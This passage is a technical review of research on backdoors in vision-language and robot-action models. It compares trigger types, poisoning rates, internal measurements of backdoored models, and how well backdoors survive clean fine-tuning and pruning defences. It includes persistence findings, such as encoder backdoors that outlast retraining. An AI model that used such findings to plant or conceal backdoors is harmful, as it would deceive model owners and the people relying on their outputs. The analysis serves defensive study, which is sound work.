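The concept beats the patch in all eight rows, but the comparison favours the concept. The researchers multiplied the loss on the concept attack's poisoned examples by 1,000 in LLaVA and by 10 in BLIP-2, and used earlier papers' settings for the other attacks. On Flickr8k, they also tested the patch on about 1,000 pictures and the concept on only the handful above the threshold. The blend does at least as well as the concept in six of the eight rows, so an encoder's familiarity with dogs gives no clear advantage over a picture spread across the whole image.

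Zhong's experiment with mismatches is a fairer comparison in one respect, because it used the same number of poisoned examples for every trigger. In LLaVA-1.5, the white square almost never worked, while mismatches made by editing the picture worked more than 90% of the time. But a mismatch also depends on the question, and editing the picture can change a large object, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from meaning rather than size.

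*BadVLA* (2025) compares a block of pixels, a mug and a stick as triggers in OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. The block had an attack success rate above 95% on every group of simulated tasks, and the stick's highest rate was 98.3%. These results are too close to 100% to show which trigger is easier to learn. The attack also relies on a specially designed training method. Ordinary data poisoning with the block either ruined the robot's normal performance or left the model insensitive to the trigger.

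Other robot studies are less useful for this comparison. *AttackVLA* (2025) combines a physical object with a phrase in the instruction. When *BackdoorVLM* paired a phrase with a patch, LLaVA-1.5 learned to respond only to the text, so a high score for the combination wouldn't show that the object matters. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) puts objects in the training data to make a robot perform a chosen action rather than just fail at its task.

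A controlled test would train one VLM on a real balloon, a white square of the same size and a blurred balloon-coloured shape. All three would appear at the same positions and in the same number of poisoned pictures. If the VLM needed fewer examples to learn the balloon trigger, the balloon's meaning would be the likely reason.

### How many scenes an object needs

An attacker might need more poisoned examples for an object trigger than for a patch, because an object's appearance varies with light, angle and distance, while a patch looks the same in every training picture. Ni and colleagues used 3,000 poisoned examples, along with 3,000 unedited copies, and did not test a smaller number. In the concept study, increasing the poisoning rate on Flickr8k from 1% to 2% raised BLIP-2's ASR for "uniform" from 16.7% to 60%.

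The training method also affects the attack success rate. When Zhan and colleagues used only one malicious example for every ten normal ones, training on the paired scenes raised it more than fivefold.

BadSem can work with few poisoned examples, but its results are inconsistent. With 50 mismatched questions about objects among 5,000 clean examples, the ASR was 94.9% in Qwen2-VL 7B on VQAv2. In another test on the same model, 150 mismatches among 3,000 clean examples gave only 35.9%. More poisoned examples and a higher poisoning rate should have raised the ASR, so training runs probably vary a great deal, and neither 50 nor 150 examples is a dependable minimum.

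### Objects that turn up by chance

The false-activation rates above mostly describe pictures without the trigger. They leave out an important case, in which the object is there but no attacker put it there. Let $q$ be the share of ordinary pictures that contain the object, and let FAR be the false-activation rate on the rest. If the backdoor responds to chance appearances as it does to planted ones, the share of ordinary pictures that produce the attacker's answer is

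$$q\cdot\mathrm{ASR}+(1-q)\cdot\mathrm{FAR}.$$

If an object appears in 2% of pictures, a backdoor with an ASR of 90% and a FAR of 1% activates on 2.8% of all pictures. Almost two-thirds of these activations come from pictures that do contain the object, and the FAR doesn't count them.

This weakens the main advantage of a backdoor, which is that ordinary tests don't reveal it. Almost no test set contains pictures with a white square in the corner, but most of the concepts suitable for the concept attack appear in 1% to 5% of Flickr8k's pictures. A test on 1,000 of those pictures could therefore produce the attacker's phrase dozens of times. The strict threshold reduces this number, but only if the model applies it.

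*FlowHijack* (2026), an attack on robot models, suggests even more common triggers: a potted plant in the background, or a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt. In a kitchen, ordinary cooking would set off a backdoor triggered by Zhan's knife. The attacker would have to choose between an object that is easy to place without suspicion and one that rarely appears by chance.

Real traffic cones may have activated the backdoor by chance in the driving tests. The cone trigger with braking as the target behavior has the highest false-activation rate in Ni's table, 3.7%, and nuScenes includes traffic cones, so some of the supposedly clean images may have contained the trigger. The evidence is weak, because the hydrant has a higher rate than the cone in LLaVA-1.5 when the target behavior is acceleration.

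Objects that resemble the trigger might also cause errors. A model trained on red balloons might respond to a red lamp, and one trained on vases might respond to a jug. Ni and Zhan do not report activation rates for such lookalikes in their main experiments.

The closest measurement of whether lookalikes matter comes from a second attack in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, which makes the model call cats something else without training on any cat pictures. The attack also made captions fail to name a teddy 97% of the time, up from 52%, and a mouse 80% of the time, up from 20%, while buses and mugs were unaffected. The researchers attribute this to the association of teddies and mice with cats. This is only a hint that lookalikes matter, because the mouse figures would fit a test set of only five pictures and the attack works differently from an ordinary object trigger.

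Cropping the object out of a real photograph would test whether the object itself activates the backdoor. For the balloon pictures, the crop should leave the person and the street in place, since all 100 photographs show someone holding the balloon. If the model still gave dangerous advice, it would be responding to something else in the scene. Neither Ni's nor Zhan's main experiments include this test. Zhan's simulator can remove a vase without changing the rest of the room, which isolates the object better than a crop does, but the researchers used those matched views for training. Cropping away a quarter, half and then three-quarters of the object would also show how much of it must remain to activate the backdoor, which matters for any model that trims the sides of a picture.

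## Measurements inside backdoored models

A trigger that works through a frozen encoder must have changed the encoder's features. An ASR close to zero can mean either that the encoder produced almost the same features with and without the trigger, or that the features differed but the trained parts of the model never learned to use the difference.

Some researchers record features, weights or attention and compare clean images with triggered ones, which shows only a correlation. Others change part of the model and check whether the backdoor still works, which can show that the backdoor depends on that part.

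### Encoder features for reflections and optimised triggers

In *MTAttack* (2026), Wang, Pang and colleagues planted up to four triggers in one model, each with its own target caption. They plotted the encoder's features with t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbours together. Pictures with different triggers overlapped heavily when the triggers came from VL-Trojan, which uses an optimised patch, or ReFool, a classifier attack that imitates reflections in glass. With MTAttack's optimised patterns, the pictures formed separate groups by trigger.

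This overlap is between triggers, so it doesn't show that the encoder confuses triggered pictures with clean ones. The success rates on LLaVA-1.5 and Flickr30K help distinguish these cases. The last column is the sum of the previous two.

| Trigger | One trigger, ASR | Four triggers, right target | Four triggers, wrong target | Any target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.8% | 92.4% | 7.4% | 99.8% |
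| SIG | 93.0% | 27.9% | 69.4% | 97.4% |
| ReFool | 97.9% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 98.5% |
| VL-Trojan | 99.9% | 92.2% | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| MTAttack | 99.9% | 98.1% | 1.9% | 100.0% |
| WaNet | 3.3% | 10.0% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

With four reflections, the model produced one of the attacker's targets 98.5% of the time but chose the right one only about half the time. It detected a reflection and often couldn't tell which. SIG's 27.9% is close to the 25% that guessing among four targets would give.

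The plots are correlational, and distances between groups on a t-SNE map are unreliable. MTAttack also optimises for the separation its plot shows, so the plot confirms that the optimisation worked. The method adjusts each pattern until the encoder places pictures containing it close together and away from both clean pictures and pictures with other patterns.

A second plot adds real pictures of the target concept. Wang and colleagues conclude from it that triggered pictures need only be far from clean ones, and needn't resemble the target. But optimising the features doesn't guarantee success. In Qwen2.5-VL, VL-Trojan with one target reached 99.5% on COCO but only 4.0% on Flickr30K.

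The feature plots leave out WaNet, the trigger for which they would be most useful. When Wang and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, the warp almost never worked in LLaVA-1.5, with an ASR of 3.3% on Flickr30K and 0.0% on COCO. The fine jitter that other groups call WaNet worked more than 95% of the time in the same model. This supports the suspicion that the two are different triggers in practice, though the training methods also differ.

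### What a probe reads after the projector

*ProjLens* (2026) examines LLaVA-1.5 after only its projector was trained on poisoned data, at a poisoning rate of 10%. *ProjLens* trains a probe, a small classifier, to distinguish triggered pictures from clean ones using the projector's output averaged over all 576 visual tokens. The accuracies below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, so guessing would score 50%.

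| Trigger | Attacker's goal | Probe accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole picture | Refusal | 85% | 91.8% |
| Green patch, 14 pixels | Added sentence | 82% | 98.3% |
| Icon at a random position | Caption of a different picture | 71% | 97.0% |
| Oil-painting style | Harmful compliance | 98% | 82.0% |
| Green patch, 7 pixels | Refusal | 52% | 1.5% |
| Faint noise patch, 14 pixels | Refusal | 45% | 7.7% |

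*ProjLens* treats separable features as a prerequisite for a successful attack, and the two failed triggers at the bottom are consistent with this. Among the four triggers that worked, however, the one easiest for the probe to separate had the lowest attack success rate.

The model responded to the icon in 97% of pictures, but the probe was right only 71% of the time, so the language model must use information that the probe doesn't detect. This is probably due to averaging, since a change in one visual token moves the average by only 1/576 of that change. A probe score near 50% therefore doesn't show that the encoder's output contains no information about the trigger.

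It is also unclear whether poor separation causes the failure to learn the backdoor or results from it, because a projector will have amplified the trigger's features only if it has learned the backdoor. Reading the encoder's features directly, token by token, would settle the question.

The 7-pixel patch would be a good test case. At full size it fills up to a quarter of one encoder square. Lyu and colleagues' 5-pixel patch filled less and still worked in about two-thirds of BLIP-2's captions, so 7 pixels isn't too small for every encoder. (If the authors pasted the patch on full-size COCO photographs, padding and resizing would have left it less than 4 pixels wide.)

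*ProjLens* also looks for trigger neurons in the projector, like those Gu and his co-authors found in their road-sign classifier. The distribution of neuron activity was nearly identical with and without the whole-picture noise trigger. This rules out a large group of specialised neurons but not a small one, because a few changed neurons among thousands would hardly alter the distribution.

### A few directions in the projector's weights

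Both *ProjLens* and Yang and colleagues compare the projector's weights before and after poisoned training. For each weight matrix, they split the change into a sum of simple terms:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term takes the component of an input vector along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and adds that multiple of $u_i$ to the output. A change is low-rank if a few terms account for nearly all of it. *ProjLens* claims only that the backdoor depends on a few of the terms. The whole change isn't low-rank. Its largest term accounts for less than half of its squared size for the oil-painting trigger and about a fifth for the other triggers.

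Yang and colleagues find those terms by comparing the poisoned change with one from clean training. They take the main input directions of each, as the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$, and compute the principal angles

$$\cos\theta_i=\text{the } i\text{th singular value of } V_A^{\top}V_B.$$

An angle near 0° means that both changes use a direction, and an angle near 90° means that one of them hardly uses it. In each of the six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, most of the top five directions had angles below 30° and one had an angle above 70°. The researchers call the directions with large angles "hijacked". In the projector's first layer, these are directions in the encoder's feature space.

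The researchers then intervened. With the hijacked directions as the columns of $D$, they replaced the poisoned weights with

$$W'=W_{\text{after}}-\Delta W\,D D^{\top},$$

and the ASR fell to 0% for every attack. Keeping only those directions gave a low ASR, so the backdoor also needs the ordinary ones.

As a control, they removed the same number of directions chosen in other ways. The table shows the ASR on COCO captions after the removal. The directions here were selected from the top ten.

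| Attack | Directions removed | Hijacked | Random, average of five draws | Most like clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 | 0% | 70.7% | 83.8% |
| Blended | 5 | 0% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| WaNet (jitter) | 4 | 0% | 60.2% | 0% |
| ISSBA | 6 | 0% | 36.9% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 0% | 60.0% | 93.4% |
| VLOOD | 7 | 0% | 42.7% | 4.5% |

Removing the ordinary directions disables the WaNet and ISSBA backdoors but not the patch and cartoon backdoors. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the backdoor's reliance on surrounding task directions. The amount removed doesn't explain it, because the cartoon backdoor lost 26% of the squared size of its weight change and the ISSBA backdoor lost only 10%.

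The evidence that faint triggers rely more on ordinary directions is thin, because TrojVLM and VLOOD both use patches and behave in opposite ways. The counts may also be misleading. If they refer to the ten directions of a single weight matrix, the six most ordinary directions for ISSBA must include at least two hijacked ones, and the seven for VLOOD at least four. WaNet would then be the only clear case of a trigger that relies on ordinary directions.

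The angle is only a way of finding candidate directions, and the causal evidence comes from removing them. The selection rule, which picks angles above 50°, also picks directions in cleanly trained models, so a large angle isn't a sign of a backdoor by itself. When Yang and colleagues penalised unusual directions during poisoned training, the patch backdoor kept an ASR of 94% to 99%. Removing every direction above 50° still left an ASR of at least 91%, and they had to lower the threshold to 20° to reach 0%.

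*ProjLens* instead removes the largest terms, without using a clean reference. For the whole-picture noise trigger, removing one term from the second layer raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 6.0% to 65.6%. For the oil-painting style trigger, removing one term from the first layer raised the share of harmless responses from 28.9% to 86.9%.

The two local triggers responded much less. With the green patch, the CIDEr caption score rose from 0.37 to at most 0.42, compared with 0.92 for clean pictures. With the icon, it rose from 0.18 to at most 0.42, compared with 0.95 for clean pictures. A low score with the green patch doesn't prove that the backdoor remained, because the model scored only 0.24 before any training on these captions, and removing useful training would also lower the score. The attacker's goals also differ between the four triggers, so this isn't a clean comparison of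 local and whole-picture designs.

The reverse intervention takes the largest terms of the poisoned change and adds them to a clean projector. For the refusal backdoor, adding one term gave an ASR of 0%, and adding three terms in each layer gave 75.4%. This result is compatible with the low ASR that Yang's group got from hijacked directions alone, because the largest terms probably include the ordinary directions that the backdoor also needs.

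### A shift that clean pictures share

*ProjLens* goes on to propose how the trigger activates the backdoor. It runs each picture through the projector before and after poisoned training and subtracts the two outputs:

$$\Delta E(x)=P_{\text{after}}(E(x))-P_{\text{before}}(E(x)).$$

The visual tokens move mainly in one shared direction, which is almost the same for clean and triggered pictures. The logit lens is a method that matches internal vectors to the model's vocabulary. When it was applied to this direction for the refusal backdoor, words from the refusal, such as "I" and "given", were prominent.

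This fits another of their measurements, in which poisoning raised the typical probability of each successive token of the refusal from 13% to 51% on clean pictures, although the model still answered normally. With the trigger, the probability was 97%. At these rates, the chance of producing a full 25-token refusal is about one in 20 million on a clean picture and about one in two with the trigger.

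If clean pictures shift in the same direction as triggered ones, the difference may lie in the length of the encoder's feature vectors, as *ProjLens* suggests. Tokens with longer vectors shifted further, with a correlation above 0.95. On this account, the trigger works by changing those lengths.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear layer, doubling the length of the input $z$ doubles $\Delta W z$, regardless of what the model learned in training. The projector isn't fully linear, but clean training would probably produce a similar correlation, and the paper doesn't include a cleanly trained model for comparison. A direct test would lengthen the feature vectors of clean pictures to match those of triggered ones and check whether the model refuses.

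### Attention to the picture and to the question

While a language model writes, each of its layers contains several attention heads. Each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. CleanSight, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, compares the share that goes to the picture with the share that goes to the question. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the ratio is

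$$S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{visual tokens}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{q,j}}{\sum_{j\in\text{prompt tokens}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{q,j}},$$

where $\alpha_{q,j}$ is the weight that the most recent token $q$ gives to token $j$. If a head gives 10% of its attention to the picture and 40% to the question, the ratio is 0.25. If a trigger changes the shares to 45% and 15%, the ratio becomes 3. (The remainder goes to other tokens, such as the model's standing instructions.)

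In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, the picture normally gets much less attention than the text. Both patches and whole-picture triggers reverse this, an effect Zhang and colleagues call attention stealing. Attention spikes on the visual tokens where a patch sits, but spreads over more tokens when the trigger is a blended cartoon. CleanSight therefore needs a slightly lower cut-off to remove all the affected tokens in the cartoon case.

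CleanSight collects the ratios from three middle layers and compares them with those from 200 clean examples. If a picture's ratios are unusual, it hides the high-attention visual tokens from all later layers.

The ratio is a correlation and depends on more than the trigger's appearance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TrojVLM's patch shifts attention less because the attack keeps most of the normal answer. When Yang and colleagues ran CleanSight on COCO captions, the remaining attack success rate was 0% for the ordinary patch and 11.7% for TrojVLM.

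### Flattening and pruning attention

The first intervention leaves the picture alone and mixes the attention on visual tokens with a uniform distribution. If $\bar\alpha$ is a head's average weight per visual token, this amounts to

$$\alpha'_j=(1-\lambda)\,\alpha_j+\lambda\,\bar\alpha.$$

The attack success rate fell quickly as $\lambda$ increased. At $\lambda=1$, where every visual token gets the same weight, the backdoor disappeared, although the image still contained the whole trigger.

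This is good evidence that the backdoor depends on attention concentrating on particular visual tokens, but poor evidence that it depends on drawing attention away from the question. Averaging the weights leaves their total unchanged, so the ratio $S$ stays the same in the layer where the averaging happens. Zhang and colleagues also give no score for ordinary answers under full flattening, so the backdoor could have failed because the model could no longer make out the picture.

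The pruning experiment counters the second objection. After CleanSight hid the high-attention tokens, the ASR was close to zero and the answers about triggered images were nearly as good as those about clean ones. Hiding a random 90% of the visual tokens instead left the ASR at 98.8% to 100% for the patch, cartoon and ISSBA triggers.

The random result is surprising for the patch. A 30-pixel patch touches at most nine visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, and the chance that at least one of nine survives is

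$$1-0.9^9=61\%.$$

The attack success rate was 100%, so the information needed to activate the backdoor must have spread to many more tokens, either in the encoder or in the early layers of the language model. The attention map shows where the spikes are, but the trigger may also be able to act from other positions.

The control may also be unequal, because CleanSight's default cut-off, a weight of 0.0001, may hide more than 90% of the image tokens. A head that spread only 6% of its attention evenly over the picture would give all 576 tokens a weight above that. A cut-off of 0.001 is more selective and also brought the ASR close to zero, so that result is more convincing.

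*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a related intervention in LLaDA-V, which fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing one token after another. The intervention masks the visual tokens with the highest saliency, a score of their influence, and the paper links backdoor activation to a small group of visual tokens. With 45% of the tokens masked, the models kept about 89% to 91% of their normal performance. In the refusal attack, the attack success rate (ASR) rose slightly under very heavy masking. A model may also refuse because it can see little of the picture, so a refusal in this kind of test is not clear evidence that the backdoor is active.

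### "Not through low-level visual patterns"

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trigger acts through abnormal attention and "does not influence prediction through low-level visual patterns". Taken literally, this can't be right, because a head computes its attention to a visual token from that token's vector, which the projector computes from features the encoder computed from pixels.

The encoder and the language model were also frozen in these experiments, so the attack did not change the language model's rules for directing attention. Training changed only the projector, which learned to turn certain features into vectors that attract attention and lead the model to output the attacker's sentence.

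Flattening interrupts this chain at a late step, so it doesn't show whether the earlier steps matter. Changing the pixels can interrupt it early, as ZIP did to WaNet's jitter. Flattening does show that, after encoding, the trigger's features have an effect in these models only if later layers attend to them selectively.

### Whether the measurements predict failures

None of these measurements has predicted which trigger styles would fail. Most of the interventions start from a working backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on so little poisoned data that the ASR was 0%, but they report no detection rates for those models.

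Their partly successful ISSBA backdoors are more informative because the attention pattern also appears for many pictures on which the attack fails. With 10% of the data poisoned, CleanSight flagged every triggered picture, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 37.1%. With 1% poisoned, CleanSight flagged 97% and the model gave the attacker's answer to 57.0%. The pattern therefore shows that the model has detected the trigger, but something else determines whether it gives the attacker's answer.

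Simple reasoning explains some known failures better than a probe does. In *BackdoorVLM*, the noise patch and stripes failed with 200 poisoned examples but worked with 1,000. The frozen encoder produced the same features both times, so those features were usable even when the triggers failed.

Measuring the encoder alone could therefore at best predict how many examples a trigger needs. Researchers could test this by applying a patch, stripes, a cartoon and the original warp separately to the same photographs, before the real preprocessing, and running the results through a clean encoder. They would compare how much each trigger changes each visual token with how much such tokens vary between ordinary photographs. They would then poison the model with increasing numbers of examples to see whether the triggers that change the tokens most need the fewest examples to work.

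## Clean fine-tuning after the backdoor is planted

A company that downloads a backdoored VLM may fine-tune it on its own clean data without suspecting anything. The new examples don't contain the trigger, so training neither rewards the backdoor nor penalises it. A single linear layer shows why that could leave the backdoor in place. One step of gradient descent on clean examples changes the layer's weights by

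$$\Delta W=-\eta\sum_i g_i z_i^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $z_i$ the features of clean example $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If a trigger adds a vector $d$ to the features, the layer's response to the trigger changes by

$$\Delta W\,d=-\eta\sum_i g_i\,(z_i\cdot d).$$

When clean pictures have almost no component along $d$, every product $z_i\cdot d$ is close to zero and the response hardly changes. This holds only approximately for the optimisers researchers use, such as AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately. Backdoors also rely on ordinary feature directions, and clean training does change those, so it may still break the backdoor.

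### Results by trigger

Yang and colleagues continued training their backdoored adapters for two passes over 1,000 clean examples, at a learning rate of 0.0002. The encoder and language model stayed frozen, so the training updated the same weights that held the backdoor. Before this training, every attack had an ASR above 92%, except VLOOD on LLaVA-1.5 captions, at 81.6%. The table gives the ASR afterwards, with scores on clean pictures before and after in parentheses (CIDEr for captions, accuracy for questions).

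| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.4% (121 → 135) | 99.2% (77 → 67) | 59.0% (71 → 71) | 7.2% (84 → 58) |
| Blended | 93.2% (130 → 137) | 98.1% (68 → 69) | 19.3% (68 → 50) | 0.2% (84 → 9) |
| WaNet (jitter) | 96.3% (121 → 130) | 87.5% (76 → 69) | 4.9% (68 → 68) | 0.0% (85 → 37) |
| ISSBA | 83.6% (127 → 136) | 94.3% (66 → 65) | 36.9% (66 → 57) | 0.0% (83 → 65) |
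| TrojVLM | 96.1% (108 → 128) | 99.0% (75 → 65) | 96.1% (79 → 63) | 0.0% (84 → 37) |
| VLOOD | 28.3% (117 → 128) | 95.5% (70 → 69) | 91.0% (25 → 70) | 94.0% (85 → 86) |

After clean fine-tuning, all four classifier triggers still had an attack success rate of at least 83.6% in LLaVA-1.5. The training did change the model, since its captions improved in all six cases, but only VLOOD's backdoor lost most of its effect.

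The near-zero results for Qwen3-VL on questions may not mean that fine-tuning removed the backdoors, because most of these models also became much worse at answering questions. The model with the cartoon backdoor scored 9 out of 100 on clean questions after fine-tuning. Only VLOOD's model kept its clean score, and it also kept the backdoor.

The Fine-Pruning results from the same experiment suggest that something went wrong in those runs. This older defence removes the neurons that respond least to clean pictures and then fine-tunes with the same settings. On Qwen3-VL questions, it left clean scores of 84 to 88, while the ASR was 94.3% for the patch, 62.5% for the cartoon and 54.9% for the jitter. Pruning should not make a backdoor stronger, so the plain fine-tuning runs were probably unstable and erased the backdoor along with much of the model's other learning, perhaps because the learning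 rate was too high for this adapter.

Clean fine-tuning removed the WaNet backdoor more convincingly from Qwen3-VL captioning, where ASR fell from 99.8% to 4.9% without any loss on clean pictures. However, the trigger in this test was the fine jitter, so the result is weak evidence about the original warp. The comparison also leaves out stripes, FTrojan's ripples and real objects.

### Whether one trigger lasts longer

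Among the four classifier triggers, the patch has the highest ASR after fine-tuning in all four columns, and either WaNet or ISSBA has the lowest. This fits the limited evidence that the WaNet and ISSBA backdoors rely more on ordinary directions in the projector. The patch did well with only 10% of the data poisoned, while Yang and colleagues had to poison up to 30% for some other triggers. Their cartoon trigger was unusually faint, with a mixing ratio of 0.1, half of that in *BackdoorVLM*, and a stronger one might have lasted longer.

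The model and task affect the ASR after fine-tuning far more than the trigger does. Averaged over the four columns, the ASR ranges from 47% for WaNet to 66% for the patch. Averaged over the four triggers, it ranges from 2% for Qwen3-VL on questions to 95% for LLaVA-1.5 on questions.

Durability also depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor, so using a patch doesn't by itself make a backdoor durable. TrojVLM and VLOOD also use patches, but with their own loss terms and output format. On LLaVA-1.5 captions, VLOOD ended at 28.3%, compared with 96.1% for TrojVLM and 98.4% for the other patch attack. On Qwen3-VL questions, VLOOD ended at 94.0%, compared with 0.0% for TrojVLM and 7.2% for the other attack.

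### Mismatches between picture and question

Zhong and colleagues tried lighter fine-tuning, using LoRA for two passes over 500 clean examples. They tested it only on BadSem, whose trigger is a mismatch between the picture and the question, so the study doesn't show whether their white-square and bomb-blend triggers persist.

For mismatches made by editing the picture, the ASR changed as follows:

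| Model | Colour, VQAv2 | Colour, GQA | Object, VQAv2 | Object, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 98.6% → 97.7% | 95.0% → 91.0% | 96.8% → 95.5% | 95.0% → 86.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97.2% → 94.4% | 93.1% → 85.0% | 95.9% → 92.2% | 91.0% → 81.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 97.1% → 94.8% | 92.3% → 90.2% | 98.4% → 97.3% | 93.3% → 92.9% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.4% → 97.2% | 94.3% → 96.6% | 97.3% → 96.5% | 93.5% → 91.7% |

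Mismatches made by changing the question lost even less, and none ended below 97.0%. (The labels in the paper's defence table appear to be in the wrong order. The figures here follow its main results, which contain the same undefended ASRs under different labels.)

These small losses may hide larger drops in the success rates of individual mismatches, because a test item counts as a success if any of its possible mismatches works. If an item has three independent mismatches and each one's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, the reported ASR falls only from 99.9% to 93.6%.

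Zhong and colleagues don't report the success rate per attempt after fine-tuning. The backdoors clearly survived, but they may have become less reliable than the table suggests.

Fine-tuning on ordinary clean data also barely weakens this trigger, because the questions in that data usually describe the picture correctly. Examples that pair mismatched questions with correct answers would counter the backdoor directly, but a defender would have to suspect this kind of trigger to include them.

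### A backdoor in the vision encoder

BadVision puts the backdoor in the encoder, which most VLM owners never retrain. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) optimise a faint noise pattern $\Delta$ that changes each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. They then train the encoder to give a triggered picture nearly the same features as a target picture of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa:

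$$E_{\text{bad}}(x+\Delta)\approx E_{\text{clean}}(x_{\text{target}}).$$

Another loss term keeps the backdoored encoder's features for ordinary pictures close to the clean encoder's. If the owner freezes the backdoored encoder and fine-tunes the rest of the VLM, the triggered picture still produces the target's features. Any projector and language model that can describe the Mona Lisa correctly will therefore describe the triggered picture as the Mona Lisa. Better training of those parts on clean data would not remove the problem and could make the false description fit the Mona Lisa more closely.

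Liu and Zhang tested the harder case, in which the owner retrains the encoder too. They fine-tuned a backdoored CLIP encoder with 336-pixel input on 30,000 clean Flickr photographs for three epochs. The ASR fell only from 100% to 94.7% on COCO, 94.0% on GQA and 93.8% on VQAv2. The average similarity between triggered features and the target's features fell from about 0.85 to 0.79. Their supplement doesn't give the learning rate, and a very low one would hardly have changed the encoder.

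The trigger is a learned pattern, so its persistence can't be attributed to any of the classifier designs. Liu and Zhang also acknowledge that changes to images as they spread online may remove the noise and prevent activation, even if the backdoor remains in the weights.

### Training time, learning rate and clean data

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect persistence:

| Study | Part that held the backdoor and was retrained | Clean examples × passes | ASR left |
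|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | projector | 1,000 × 2 | 28% to 99% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | adapter feeding several layers of the language model | 1,000 × 2 | 0% to 96% |
| Zhong and colleagues | LoRA weights | 500 × 2 | 81% to 100% |
| Liu and Zhang | vision encoder | 30,000 × 3 | 94% to 95% |

In the Swedish road-sign experiment by Gu and his co-authors, the backdoor sat in layers that the new owner did not retrain. That doesn't explain why most of the backdoors survived here, because all three groups retrained the kind of weights that held the backdoor.

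The amount of clean data doesn't explain the differences either. The encoder processed 90,000 clean images and kept an ASR of about 94%, while Qwen3-VL's adapter processed only 2,000 and the ASR of three of its six caption backdoors fell below 40%.

Learning rate is a more plausible cause, because a rate high enough to overwrite a backdoor can also overwrite useful skills. Zhong and colleagues' default rate was 0.0001, half of Yang and colleagues' rate. With Zhong and colleagues' default batch size, the defence would have made only about 250 updates. But LoRA weights and a full adapter respond differently to the same rate, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

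The choice of clean data could make fine-tuning more or less likely to remove the backdoor. A backdoored model already does well on clean examples from its own task, so the loss is low and the updates are small. Examples from another task would change the weights more but could damage performance on the original task. None of the three groups varied the clean data while holding the rest of the fine-tuning fixed.

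### Removing part of the weights

Yang and colleagues also tested defences that delete weights or neurons. Besides Fine-Pruning, they used ANP, which prunes neurons that are especially sensitive to small adversarial changes, and CLP, which prunes channels with unusually large weights and needs no data. The ASRs for LLaVA-1.5 were:

| Attack | Fine-Pruning, captions | Fine-Pruning, questions | ANP, captions | ANP, questions | CLP, captions | CLP, questions |
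|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.6% | 4.5% | 74.2% | 83.0% | 59.8% | 4.1% |
| Blended | 86.9% | 97.9% | 86.0% | 90.4% | 51.8% | 94.3% |
| WaNet (jitter) | 52.3% | 21.7% | 81.6% | 4.1% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| ISSBA | 17.0% | 89.5% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 92.2% |
| TrojVLM | 3.7% | 69.9% | 44.8% | 42.4% | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| VLOOD | 0.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 84.8% |

Here the cartoon is the most durable classifier trigger in five of the six columns, while the patch, which lasted best under plain fine-tuning, almost stops working in three. In Qwen3-VL, ANP and CLP left every attack above 93%. A trigger's durability therefore depends on both the defence and the model. Some of the low figures also come with a large drop in clean performance. For example, ANP cut ISSBA's ASR on questions to 0.2%, but the clean score fell from 66 to 18.

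OrthoPurify, the researchers' own defence, removes the hijacked directions from the adapter's weights and brought the ASR to 0% in all 24 combinations of attack, model and task. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the original public adapter on 64 clean examples for eight steps, just long enough to find the directions that clean training uses. For the patch in LLaVA-1.5, the whole process took 46 seconds, compared with 1,521 for ordinary clean fine-tuning.

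OrthoPurify requires the original weights, and it sometimes lowers scores on clean pictures. The largest loss was 9 points, for VLOOD on question answering with LLaVA-1.5. When the clean examples came from Flickr30k instead of COCO, the patch's ASR still fell to 0%, but CIDEr dropped from 121 to 112. OrthoPurify also works on the encoder, where it reduced BadVision's ASR from 96.9% to 6.8%, close to the 2.7% false-alarm rate on clean pictures.

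Yang and colleagues argue that the other defences leave the backdoor's structure in place. They measure the share of the weight change that remains along the hijacked directions $D$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_l\lVert\Delta W'_l D_l\rVert^2}{\sum_l\lVert\Delta W_l D_l\rVert^2},$$

with $\Delta W_l$ for layer $l$ before the defence and $\Delta W'_l$ after it. Clean fine-tuning and the three pruning methods all left at least 93%, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. For clean fine-tuning, this is what the calculation for a linear layer predicts. But a high $r$ doesn't mean that the backdoor still works, since Fine-Pruning reduced the patch's ASR to 0.6% on captions.

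In another test, the researchers poisoned the defended models again. After Fine-Pruning or CLP, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR, while the model cleaned with OrthoPurify relearned the backdoor more slowly. The quick relearning is weak evidence that traces of the old backdoor remained, because the test did not include a model that had never had a backdoor. Such a model might also learn quickly, since Zhang and colleagues needed only about 30 poisoned examples to plant a patch trigger in LLaVA-1.5.

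### Training defences that act on poisoned data

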